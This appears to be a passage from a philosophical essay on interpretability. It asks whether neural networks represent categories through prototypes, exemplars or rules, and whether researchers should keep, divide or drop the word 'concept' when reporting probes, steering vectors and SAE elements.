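### Inputs that separate the kinds

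Smith and Minda's 1998 experiments separated prototypes from exemplars by including exceptions. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes the design, in which each item has six binary features and the prototypes of the two categories are 000000 and 111111. Most members of the first category, such as 100000, differ from their prototype in one feature, but the exception, 111101, shares only one feature with it.

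A prototype model puts the exception in the wrong category because the exception is much closer to 111111. An exemplar model that has stored the exception can get it right if similarity falls steeply enough with distance for one exact match to outweigh several near ones. The paper's learning system got the exceptions wrong early in training and right later. A single system produced both patterns, even though the change looks like a switch from prototypes to exemplars.

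Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted another method from psychology to separate exemplars from rules. In their illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner has to name a green circle after one of two kinds of training:

- **Zero shot.** The learner sees green diamonds and purple diamonds, but no circles.
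- **Partial exposure.** The learner also sees purple circles.

A learner that follows the color rule calls the green circle a dax in both conditions. A learner that compares the circle with stored examples also calls it a dax after zero-shot training, because the circle shares a feature only with the green diamonds, which are daxes. After partial exposure, the circle has the color of a dax and the shape of some feps, so this learner's stored examples support both labels. The drop in accuracy between the two conditions therefore measures how exemplar-like a learner is.

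After testing the method on simple artificial data, Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to film reviews, using an LSTM, an older type of network for processing text. Sentiment replaced color, and the presence of the word "film" replaced shape. The network classified 84 percent of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition, but only 30.1 percent after partial exposure.

Part of this drop also occurred because the word "film" was easier for the network to learn than sentiment. When both predicted the label equally well in training and then conflicted in the test, the network followed sentiment only 19.7 percent of the time. But in tests on photographs of faces, some of the drop remained after the researchers corrected for such biases. For example, one network that had seen no blond men in training recognized them as men 60 percent of the time. This rose to 75 percent when the researchers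 also removed the blond women from the training data.

The design doesn't separate rules from prototypes. Suppose green is coded as 1 and purple as 0, and circle as 1 and diamond as 0. The green circle is then at (1, 1). The average dax is at (1, 0), which is 1 unit away. If half the feps are circles, the average fep is at (0, 0.5), about 1.12 units away. A prototype model would therefore label the green circle "dax", which is the label the rule would also give.

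### Knowledge in weights and examples in prompts

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial exposure test to transformers, the type of network that most language models use. A transformer can draw on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or on examples in the prompt. Using examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

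The researchers first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data. The transformers always followed the rule when the relevant examples were in the training data. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the transformers chose the two labels about equally often, as an exemplar learner would.

Large language models behaved differently when the researchers described objects to them using color and shape words and labeled the objects with nonsense words. A model with 70 billion parameters (weights) generalized partly by rules, even though the examples were in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model was almost purely exemplar-like. A small transformer also learned to follow rules in context once its training included problems that required this. The difference between generalizing from weights and from prompts therefore depends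 on what a model has learned to do, and isn't fixed by its architecture.

The same gap in the design leaves open the possibility that when the small transformers followed the "rule", they were comparing the new item with the average of each class. The results are evidence against exemplars in those cases, but they don't show whether the transformers used a rule or a prototype.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalize surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning (further training on new data), and that they sometimes generalize better when the same information is in a prompt. Its tests differed from those of Chan and colleagues, so it doesn't contradict their results, but it makes it hard to say in general that weights hold rules and prompts hold exemplars.

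Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with ordinary classifiers that had learned from the same examples. Across six sets of texts, the models' answers were on average closer to those of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a text according to the most similar examples, than to those of logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature. This suggests that the models use exemplars, but neither classifier is a prototype model, so the result doesn't rule out prototypes. When the examples had little relevance to the new text, the language models did better than both classifiers, probably because they relied on what they had learned in training.

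### Heads that copy and heads that encode the task

If a model used stored cases in one process and summaries or rules in another, different attention heads might be responsible for each. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so it reuses a particular case. A function-vector head carries a compact encoding of the task. The top 2 percent of heads of each kind did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15 percent in the others.

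Disabling the function-vector heads made the models much worse at tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, at least in models with over a billion parameters. The induction heads did affect how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

The two kinds of head are related, even though these results seem to separate copying cases from using something more abstract. Function-vector heads typically scored higher on copying than about 90 percent of all heads. Many of them started as induction heads and became function-vector heads during training, while no head changed in the other direction.

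It is also unclear what a function vector would be in Machery's terms. It encodes what to do with an input, such as give its opposite, rather than what the members of a category are like. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies how the contributions of single examples add up to one vector, and on that account the vector would be a kind of summary. But *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads" that help models with abstract relations, and suggests that their outputs are function vectors, which would make a function vector more like a rule.

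Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied categories more directly. They prompted three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with labelled sentences. In one example, pleasant sentences were labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". About twenty attention heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the position of its label. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety later heads attend to labels with a matching class and copy them.

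This memory has a separate entry for each example, as an exemplar theorist would expect, but there is almost no exemplar effect. When the researchers replaced one example with a sentence of the opposite class and kept the original label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18. When they replaced it with another sentence of the same class, the odds changed by only about 8 percent. The model therefore stores the examples separately but uses an abstraction from each, namely its class. A hybridist could reasonably cite this as an example of two kinds of information in one process.

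Smaller networks can have more clearly separate mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which each state depends only on the one before. One mechanism finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and uses what followed them. Another pools information from the whole prompt to identify which process produced it, then retrieves that process's probabilities from the weights.

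The networks came to rely on retrieval when the training data contained few processes, and on the prompt when it contained many. At intermediate numbers, the same network first used the prompt and later switched to retrieval. Using earlier occurrences in the prompt is a little like using exemplars, and retrieving a process's probabilities is a little like using a stored summary. However, the networks were predicting sequences, not sorting things into categories.

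### When prototypes and exemplars give the same answer

In some networks, no test of the answers could separate prototypes from exemplars. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and kept going long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. Four things happened in the last layer, which they call neural collapse:

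- The activations for each class shrank toward the class average.
- The class averages became equally distant from the overall average and spread out at the widest equal angles possible.
- The weights that the network uses to recognize each class lined up with the class average.
- The network increasingly chose whichever class had the nearest average, which is the prototype rule.

The exemplar rule then gives the same answer. Suppose the collapse is complete, so that every stored image of class k has exactly the average activation for that class, and suppose each class has n images. The exemplar formula from the first section becomes:

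sum for class k = n × exp(−c × distance to average k)

P(k) = exp(−c × distance to average k) / (the same expression, added up over all classes)

The n cancels in the second line, so the most probable class is always the one with the nearest average. In the moth example, the two rules disagreed because the one dark A moth was far from its species' average. If all the stored A moths had scored 2.5 and all the B moths 7, the exemplar formula would also have given B, with a probability of about 0.99.

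The classes have to be the same size, as they were in Papyan and colleagues' experiments. If class A had ten times as many images as class B and c were 1, the exemplar rule would classify an image as A even if A's average were up to 2.3 units farther away than B's.

Real networks collapse only partly. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, beginning before the network stops making errors. The two rules can still agree under partial collapse. If every stored activation is within a distance r of its class average, the rules agree whenever the nearest average is closer than the next nearest by more than 2r.

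*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that activations collapsed for training images but not for new ones. This makes neural collapse less useful for explaining how well networks handle new images, but it doesn't affect the derivation, which allows a new image's activation to be anywhere. More importantly, neural collapse is a finding about the last layer of classifiers. An earlier layer may keep the differences between members of a class, and a language model needn't collapse at all. However, something similar to collapse may happen within a prompt. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a way of using attention that separates the classes of examples and moves a new item toward the right cluster if it starts close enough.

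The collapsed last layer of a classifier stores one set of weights for each class and no list of individual images, so it is more natural to say that it contains prototypes than exemplars. But the individual images may have left traces in earlier layers.

Similar problems arise in studies of training. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked how GPT-2 small, an early language model, learned which words follow different verbs. The model began to predict different words after verbs like "give" and "sell" than after verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before its predictions began to differ between verbs within either class. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns abstractions before it learns about individual verbs.

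*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) applied the same criteria to simulated learners that memorize each verb separately and have no representation of classes. One of these learners still seemed to learn the classes first in 85 percent of runs, because the test for classes detects any consistent difference, however small, while the test for individual verbs requires a difference of a fixed size. Jian and Manning's timing is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 forms abstractions first, though GPT-2 could still do so.

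Houghton and Kapatsinski add that the distinction may not be well defined in a network, because the same weights encode what is specific to a verb and what it shares with its class. Their claim is more plausible for knowledge in weights than for examples in a prompt, because each example has its own position and researchers can change one without changing the others, as Gao and Gao did.

### What would count as a theory

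A network can follow a rule without having the causal or law-like knowledge that Machery calls a theory. Someone with a theory of airplanes knows that wings are part of what makes something an airplane, while passengers are merely common on airplanes. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction.

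In the first study, 84 people rated 208 statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9 and fell only to 2.6 when the statement said that they have wings *because* they are airplanes. The same change lowered the rating for the statement about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The researchers also measured how closely six older language models' representations of each category matched those of its properties. Once the researchers controlled for how common each property was, these models largely failed to distinguish properties like wings from properties like passengers. GPT-3.5 barely distinguished them, but GPT-4 clearly did.

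This is the most direct of these tests because it concerns what people know about ordinary categories. But the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings and didn't examine their activations. GPT-4 might have a causal model of airplanes, or it might have learned what people tend to say about them.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a network can learn a rule. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbors) are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never showed the network the correct output for one of them. The network could learn that output only indirectly, because a wrong guess causes errors in later rows.

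Similarity gives the wrong answer here. If the missing pattern is 111, the correct output is 1, but the three most similar patterns (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Gray proves that nearest-neighbor methods and several other similarity-based methods must fail. A prototype model also fails, because the remaining patterns that give 1 average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), while those that give 0 average to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is closer to 111.

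Only 8 of 80 runs found the missing output after 50 passes through the data. But when Gray trained longer on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In successful networks, a probe could recover the correct answer only after the second layer, so the network computes it in that layer.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found evidence against law-like knowledge in a transformer. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed with the data the researchers used. They conclude that the model relied on separate shortcuts for different tasks.

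The model may have known more than fine-tuning brought out, but the two results may also be compatible. Gray's network could not predict later rows correctly without the missing part of the rule, whereas Kepler predicted orbits very well before anyone knew Newton's law. Networks may learn a law only when their training task requires it. Neither experiment involved a category such as dogs or airplanes, so they show at most that networks can have the sort of knowledge a theory would need.

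### Building in several kinds, and testing for all three

Engineers can also give a system several kinds of concept on purpose. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, cite Machery's book and psychological evidence that people have several kinds of concept, and recommend the same variety for artificial systems. In the systems they describe, a conceptual space, where closeness represents similarity, handles fast categorization by typical features, while symbols handle slower reasoning, such as working out where a concept belongs in a taxonomy. Developers have combined these systems with ACT-R and CLARION, two general computer models of human thought.

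This division differs from Machery's. Lieto and colleagues suggest that categorization by typical features is fast whether it uses prototypes, exemplars or theories, so all three could belong to the same component. They also want conceptual spaces to serve as a common language between different kinds of representation, which a hybridist would welcome. Engineers divided this system into parts, so it can't show whether training would divide a network in the same way.

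No study appears to have tested for prototypes, exemplars and theories in a single trained network. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) fitted prototype and exemplar models to the choices of people and trained networks, but did not fit a theory-based model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from language models to categorize objects, with about 91 percent accuracy using a prototype rule and 87 percent using an exemplar rule. These results show that the representations contain enough information for either rule, but not that the models use either one.

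Existing designs could be combined, because each kind of knowledge would produce a different pattern of answers:

| Test | Prototypes | Exemplars | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exception 111101, after learning its category | Wrong | Right | Depends on the rule |
| The green circle, after partial exposure | Dax | Undecided | Dax |
| The missing pattern of three cells | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A researcher could put versions of all three into prompts for one language model. A fourth test would have to involve causal knowledge, like the moth's parentage, since a model can count cells without it. The researcher could then patch the model's attention heads one at a time to see which ones affect each answer. If Machery's hypothesis extends to networks, different heads should matter when the model uses a remembered case, a summary or a cause. If the same heads mattered every time, the simpler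 explanation would be that the model has one process that can use all three kinds of information.

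## Whether interpretability should drop, divide or keep the word "concept"

Machery's rule for dropping a scientific term depends on whether the term helps a science reach its goals. He wrote it for psychology, and extending it to networks is an inference. But the rule doesn't mention prototypes, exemplars or theories, so it can be applied to interpretability even though nobody has found all three in a single network. Machery says that theoretical terms in many sciences, though perhaps not all, serve mainly to pick out natural kinds. Interpretability may be an exception, because many of its researchers want to control a model or make it understandable to its users, as well as classify what is inside it. If so, the variety of things called "concepts" is only a weak reason to drop the word, and the case for dropping it has to rest mainly on the trouble the word causes.

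### One word and four aims

Researchers want to explain and predict what a model does, change it, and tell other people about it. The word "concept" is more useful for some of these aims than for others.

The word "concept" adds little to an explanation. According to Williams and colleagues, a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities and shows how their organization produces a behavior. Someone who says that a model wrote a glowing restaurant review because it has the concept of praise hasn't identified any part. Readers may think a part has been identified, because other researchers use "concept" for a direction or an SAE element.

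In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths counts a category as a natural kind if findings about a sample of its members extend reliably to the rest. This is a useful standard for judging whether a term helps researchers make predictions. "Steering vector" meets it fairly well. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked best near the mean difference for both truthfulness and sentiment, so someone who knew one result could have predicted the other. "Concept" does worse, because a researcher who learns that a probe can detect truth in a model can't infer from this whether an SAE will contain an element for truth.

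The word "concept" can do the most harm when someone wants to change a model. Suppose a paper reports locating a model's concept of truth and gives a vector taken from a probe. An engineer who adds that vector to the activations may get only a fraction of the effect of adding the mean-difference vector.

The word "concept" is most useful for informing people. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for theorists from explanations for non-specialists. A doctor who uses software to examine photographs of skin may want to know whether it relied on a mole's irregular border or on the ruler next to the mole. The doctor already has both concepts, so the word is natural here. But a member of the public who hears that a chatbot has a concept of truth may conclude that it tries to be honest, which does not follow.

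### "This model has a concept of truth"

A hypothetical case shows how much the word can hide. A team tests a language model on short statements, such as "Oslo is the capital of Norway", and announces that the model has a concept of truth. The announcement could mean any of five things. (The list is only an illustration, and researchers could divide the claim differently.)

- People can label the statements as true or false.
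- A probe can tell from the model's activations which statements are true.
- Adding a certain vector to the activations makes the model answer more questions correctly.
- Some component of the model responds to true statements in the same way whatever their format.
- An SAE trained on the model has an element that is active mainly on true statements.

The labels are well supported if several people agree on them and reference works confirm them, but they show nothing about the model. They may also fit familiarity as well as they fit truth, since the true statements in such a set are often ones that people repeat. To separate the two, the team needs popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, and true statements that few people have heard.

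The same problem affects the probe. Suppose the test consists of 50 familiar truths, 40 unfamiliar falsehoods and 10 popular misconceptions. A probe that detects only familiarity will classify 90 of the 100 statements correctly but get every misconception wrong. Success on the misconceptions, and on topics absent from the training examples, would be much better evidence that the probe detects truth than the overall score. Williams and colleagues describe the general problem of explaining what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Even passing every such test wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

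To support the claim about steering, the team should show that its vector increases correct answers more than random vectors with similar side effects do. Half the right answers should be "no", because if most were "yes", a vector that merely makes the model more agreeable would seem to make it more truthful. A vector that passes this test does affect the answers, but the model may not use the same vector to recognize true statements when it reads them.

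A component that is independent of format would respond similarly to a true statement whether it appeared in English, in French or in a multiple-choice question, and differently to false statements. This would be evidence of something more general than a response tied to one kind of prompt. But the component might have little influence on the answers, like the heads behind Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors, so the team would have to disable it and check whether the answers change.

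The claim about the SAE is well supported if the element is active on most new true statements and few false ones, and if a second SAE, trained from a different random start, has a similar element. Even then, the model may not use what the element detects. The absence of such an element would not show that the model lacks a representation of truth, because an SAE can spread one concept over many elements.

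Suppose the probe and the vector pass their tests, but the team finds no format-independent component and no suitable SAE element. Two researchers could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the model has a concept of truth or only some habits that depend on the prompt.

*Against Natural Kind Eliminativism* (Conix and Chi, 2020) discusses a challenge from the philosopher Ian Hacking that applies here. Hacking thought philosophers should give up the term "natural kind". He told them to take any discussion that advances our understanding of science and delete every mention of natural kinds, and he predicted that the result would be simpler and clearer. The team's announcement would be clearer if it listed the successful tests and left out "concept".

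However, the five claims leave out the original announcement's suggestion that the results have a common source. The team could test this by removing the information that the probe reads from an early layer. If the model then answered fewer questions correctly, and a later component stopped distinguishing true statements from false ones, the results would probably share a source. "The model's concept of truth" would be a reasonable name for that source. Until someone runs such a test, the phrase is best understood as the name of a hypothesis.

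### Emotions, vitamins and natural kinds

Machery cites earlier proposals to drop "emotion" from psychology as a precedent for dropping "concept". Those proposals were based on work by Griffiths, who argues that "emotion" covers at least two very different sorts of process. One is brief and automatic, and depends on old brain structures that people share with many other animals, as when someone waiting outside a nightclub feels a sharp poke in the back and spins around with a threatening expression. The other takes more complex thought and can last for hours, as when someone thinks over a failing marriage and feels deep guilt. Griffiths doubts that a theory of either process will explain the other.

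He compares "emotion" with "vitamin". Vitamins are easy to define as substances that people need but can't make for themselves, or can make only in good conditions. But they are chemically diverse and do different things in the body, so it would make little sense to look for a general theory of vitamins. Doctors and food manufacturers still say "vitamin", and it does no harm because nobody expects all vitamins to work alike. The comparison suggests that interpretability researchers don't have to eliminate the word "concept" entirely. They could use it when they talk to users and avoid it when they describe mechanisms.

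Griffiths also makes a point that counts against Weiskopf's practice of defining concepts by the job they do. The wings of bats and birds do the same job and have similar aerodynamic properties, but their internal structures are very different. Animals that inherited a trait from a common ancestor are much more likely to share its mechanism, which is why studies of fear in rats can reveal a lot about fear in people. If a concept in a network is whatever lets the model recognize and use some content, two concepts may do this through different mechanisms. The definition may be fine for comparing models' abilities, but it is a poor guide to the mechanisms behind them.

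Conix and Chi draw a different lesson from the debate about natural kinds. They accept that no single theory fits everything philosophers call a natural kind, and that the term may play no useful part in theories, but they keep the term because it helps people do research. Biologists, for example, have used "gene" in at least three ways. Classical geneticists had no general theory of how organisms develop, but they could study and manipulate a process by finding mutations that disrupted it. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position when they find a vector that changes a model's answers before they understand why it works.

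A loose term can also help researchers study how its different meanings are related. According to Conix and Chi, Hampton made this point in reply to Machery, arguing that psychologists need "concept" as a framework for connecting prototypes, exemplars and theories. For truth, the corresponding question is whether the probe, the vector and the component have a common source. A researcher can ask this without the word "concept", but might be less likely to think of it if each result had an unrelated name.

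Conix and Chi also argue that a shared phrase holds a research community together. They took 96 articles on natural kinds, published in eleven philosophy journals between 2001 and 2017, and checked which authors cited the same works. The authors formed one well-connected network, whereas those who wrote 62 articles on objectivity formed several poorly connected groups. Conix and Chi also studied 504 authors who had cited the natural-kinds articles in papers outside philosophy. On average, about 83 percent of these authors' references to the eleven journals were to articles on natural kinds.

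The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Conix and Chi chose these authors for having cited an article on natural kinds. Anyone who had cited only one article from the journals would automatically score 100 percent. The comparison with objectivity is better evidence that the community is close-knit, but it doesn't show that the phrase keeps it together, since people who work on the same problem would probably cite one another whatever they called it.

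Many interpretability researchers already say "feature" instead of "concept". Conix and Chi would keep a loose term if the research it makes possible is still producing new understanding and no other term could serve the same purpose. Research on concepts in networks meets the first condition. For example, it has found the circle that represents days of the week and the gap between probing and steering. The second condition is harder to judge, because researchers could have done much of the same work using "feature" or "representation". But "feature" is just as ambiguous as "concept", so replacing one with the other would achieve little.

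Löhr points out that psychologists can stop arguing about whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories without dropping the word "concept". Interpretability researchers could similarly stop asking whether concepts are really directions or points, and ask which description best fits a particular set of activations.

Finding that a word covers several things also doesn't show that it covers nothing. Ramsey argues for keeping these two claims separate in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*. Eliminative materialism, in its usual form, is the view that beliefs and some other familiar mental states don't exist. Breaking a category into several is less drastic. Ramsey finds it ironic that people who insist on separating different things under one label often call their own position a form of eliminativism. If a model's representation of truth turned out to have several parts, the model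 would still represent truth. It would be far more radical to find that no probe, vector or component had anything to do with truth.

### How networks differ from minds

The case for dropping "concept" from psychology may not carry over to machines, because researchers can inspect and change their internals. Psychologists must infer prototypes and exemplars from people's answers, reaction times and brain scans, so a dispute about them can last for decades. Two teams that disagree about a model's concept of truth can exchange their vectors and test them on the same model, so it is easy to find out what each team meant and the word's vagueness does less damage.

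But the same access makes division more attractive. Machery admits that there are several theories of prototypes, of exemplars and of theories, and that it is unclear which are right, so his replacement terms are themselves somewhat vague. A term like "the mean difference between these true and false statements at layer 12" is precise enough for another researcher to calculate.

Engineers can also make concepts uniform on purpose, as they do in a simple concept bottleneck model. The argument from variety doesn't apply to such a model, but it does apply to a language model, whose designers didn't specify how it should represent anything.

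Some networks have something like ancestry, because developers often make several models by further training the same original. If Griffiths's point about inherited traits extends to networks, a steering vector should carry over between such models more reliably than between separately trained ones. That would be a reason to classify representations partly by their origin, which the word "concept" does not distinguish.

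Another difference is that interpretability has to be useful to people who don't study it. A psychologist can tell colleagues that a participant used an exemplar without the participant needing to know the term, but the user of a bottleneck model has to understand "irregular border" to correct the model's mistake about it. This is a strong reason to keep a word for contents that people recognize, though not to use the same word for the vectors that represent them.

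Interpretability methods also help create the units they report. Because of feature splitting, for example, the number of SAE elements for a concept depends partly on the researcher's choices. Psychologists have a milder version of this problem, since an artificial category in an experiment may encourage people to memorize its members. But psychologists usually study knowledge that people had before the experiment or formed during it, whereas an SAE's dictionary is a separate object that researchers train after the model itself.

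Machery's argument for elimination requires concepts themselves to be of different kinds, but the variety of SAE elements, probes and vectors may come from the variety of methods. That possibility weakens the case for elimination. It strengthens the case for more precise terms, because readers can't judge a claim that a model has 40 concepts related to truth unless they know the size of the dictionary and how the labels were chosen.

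### Where division should stop

If researchers named every result after its method, they would soon have too many names. Four SAE designs, three dictionary sizes and ten layers would give a single model 120 SAE-based "concepts of truth", not counting any found with probes. A researcher who found an element with one design would have no obvious way to compare it with an element found with another.

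Novick and Haueis (2023) discuss an older version of this problem in *Patchworks and operations*. Operationalists hold that the procedure for measuring something contributes to the meaning of the term for it. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that if the procedure supplied the whole meaning, each new procedure would create a new concept. Present-day operationalists avoid this by letting other things contribute to the meaning, and by linking procedures that give matching results where both apply.

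For example, engineers can test a material's hardness by pressing a hard point into it, squeezing it with a durometer, or wearing it away with dry sand. The pressing and squeezing tests both work on nylon, and engineers can calibrate them to agree. The pressing and sand tests agree about one kind of knife but disagree about another made of tool steel, because resisting a dent and resisting wear are different properties. Novick and Haueis still think "hardness" can be a coherent concept, because each test follows the same general strategy of finding a measurable way that a material resists mechanical force and assigning values to it.

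Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation and functional role, suggest a similar strategy for interpretability. A probe covers only part of the test, as does a steering vector that nobody has tested for detection. Researchers could call both evidence about a concept and reserve "the model's concept" for something that passes the whole test. This would limit how far the word is divided, since researchers would use one name for methods whose results agree and separate names for methods used to answer different questions.

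Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, sets three conditions for keeping a term with several related meanings. The techniques must give reliable results, each must apply to a homogeneous set of things, and the properties they pick out must help to describe, classify or explain how those things behave. Some uses of "concept" in interpretability would fail these conditions. In the study that Poeta and colleagues describe, two sets of example images gave almost perpendicular vectors for "bag", so that technique wasn't reliable. A set of statements that mixed geography, predictions and lines from novels would probably not be homogeneous, since "true" may not mean the same thing for all of them.

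These conditions can rule out bad uses, but they don't determine how many good ones there are. The history of "emotion" suggests that this question may never be fully settled. Griffiths treated quick reactions like the one outside the nightclub as "basic emotions", a narrower and more useful category. Other critics have said that the idea of basic emotions is itself no longer scientifically useful. *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions* answers them by restating the theory so that experiments can settle the disagreements. Researchers who replace "concept" with "steering vector" should expect similar arguments about whether all steering vectors work in the same way.

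Complete division therefore has serious drawbacks, and a single unqualified word is misleading. A compromise would be to keep the general word but require a qualifier whenever someone reports a result, such as "a concept that a probe can detect", "a concept that we can steer", or "an SAE element labeled as truth". Engineers similarly name the test when they report a hardness value. A search or survey could still group the results under the general word, and readers would know from the qualifier what the evidence was.

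One objection is that people will drop the qualifier, especially in titles and news reports. Another is that even a clear definition may not prevent misunderstanding. A philosopher of physics explained what he meant by a theory, then argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent. Critics replied that it is consistent, largely because they understood the theory slightly differently. Some philosophers of science conclude that researchers should avoid a term altogether in debates where it causes trouble, but keep using it elsewhere. They think avoiding it is most justified when the term is used for many purposes and an argument depends heavily on it.

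By that standard, "Does this model have a concept of truth?" is a bad central question for a paper, but "concept bottleneck model" is a harmless name. The two proposals work well together. Adding a qualifier to "concept" is enough when the word only introduces a result, but stating the result without the word is safer when the conclusion depends on what counts as a concept.

Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, use two cases where scientists tidied up their own terms to ask when a term with several meanings has become too complicated. Interpretability researchers could test more directly whether the word "concept" misleads their colleagues. They could give one group a summary that says a model has a concept of truth, and another group the same summary, except that it says a probe can detect truth. Both groups would then predict whether adding the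 probe's vector will make the model more truthful, and whether the result will hold in another language. If the first group made more mistakes, researchers would have the kind of evidence of harm that Machery's argument about psychology lacked.
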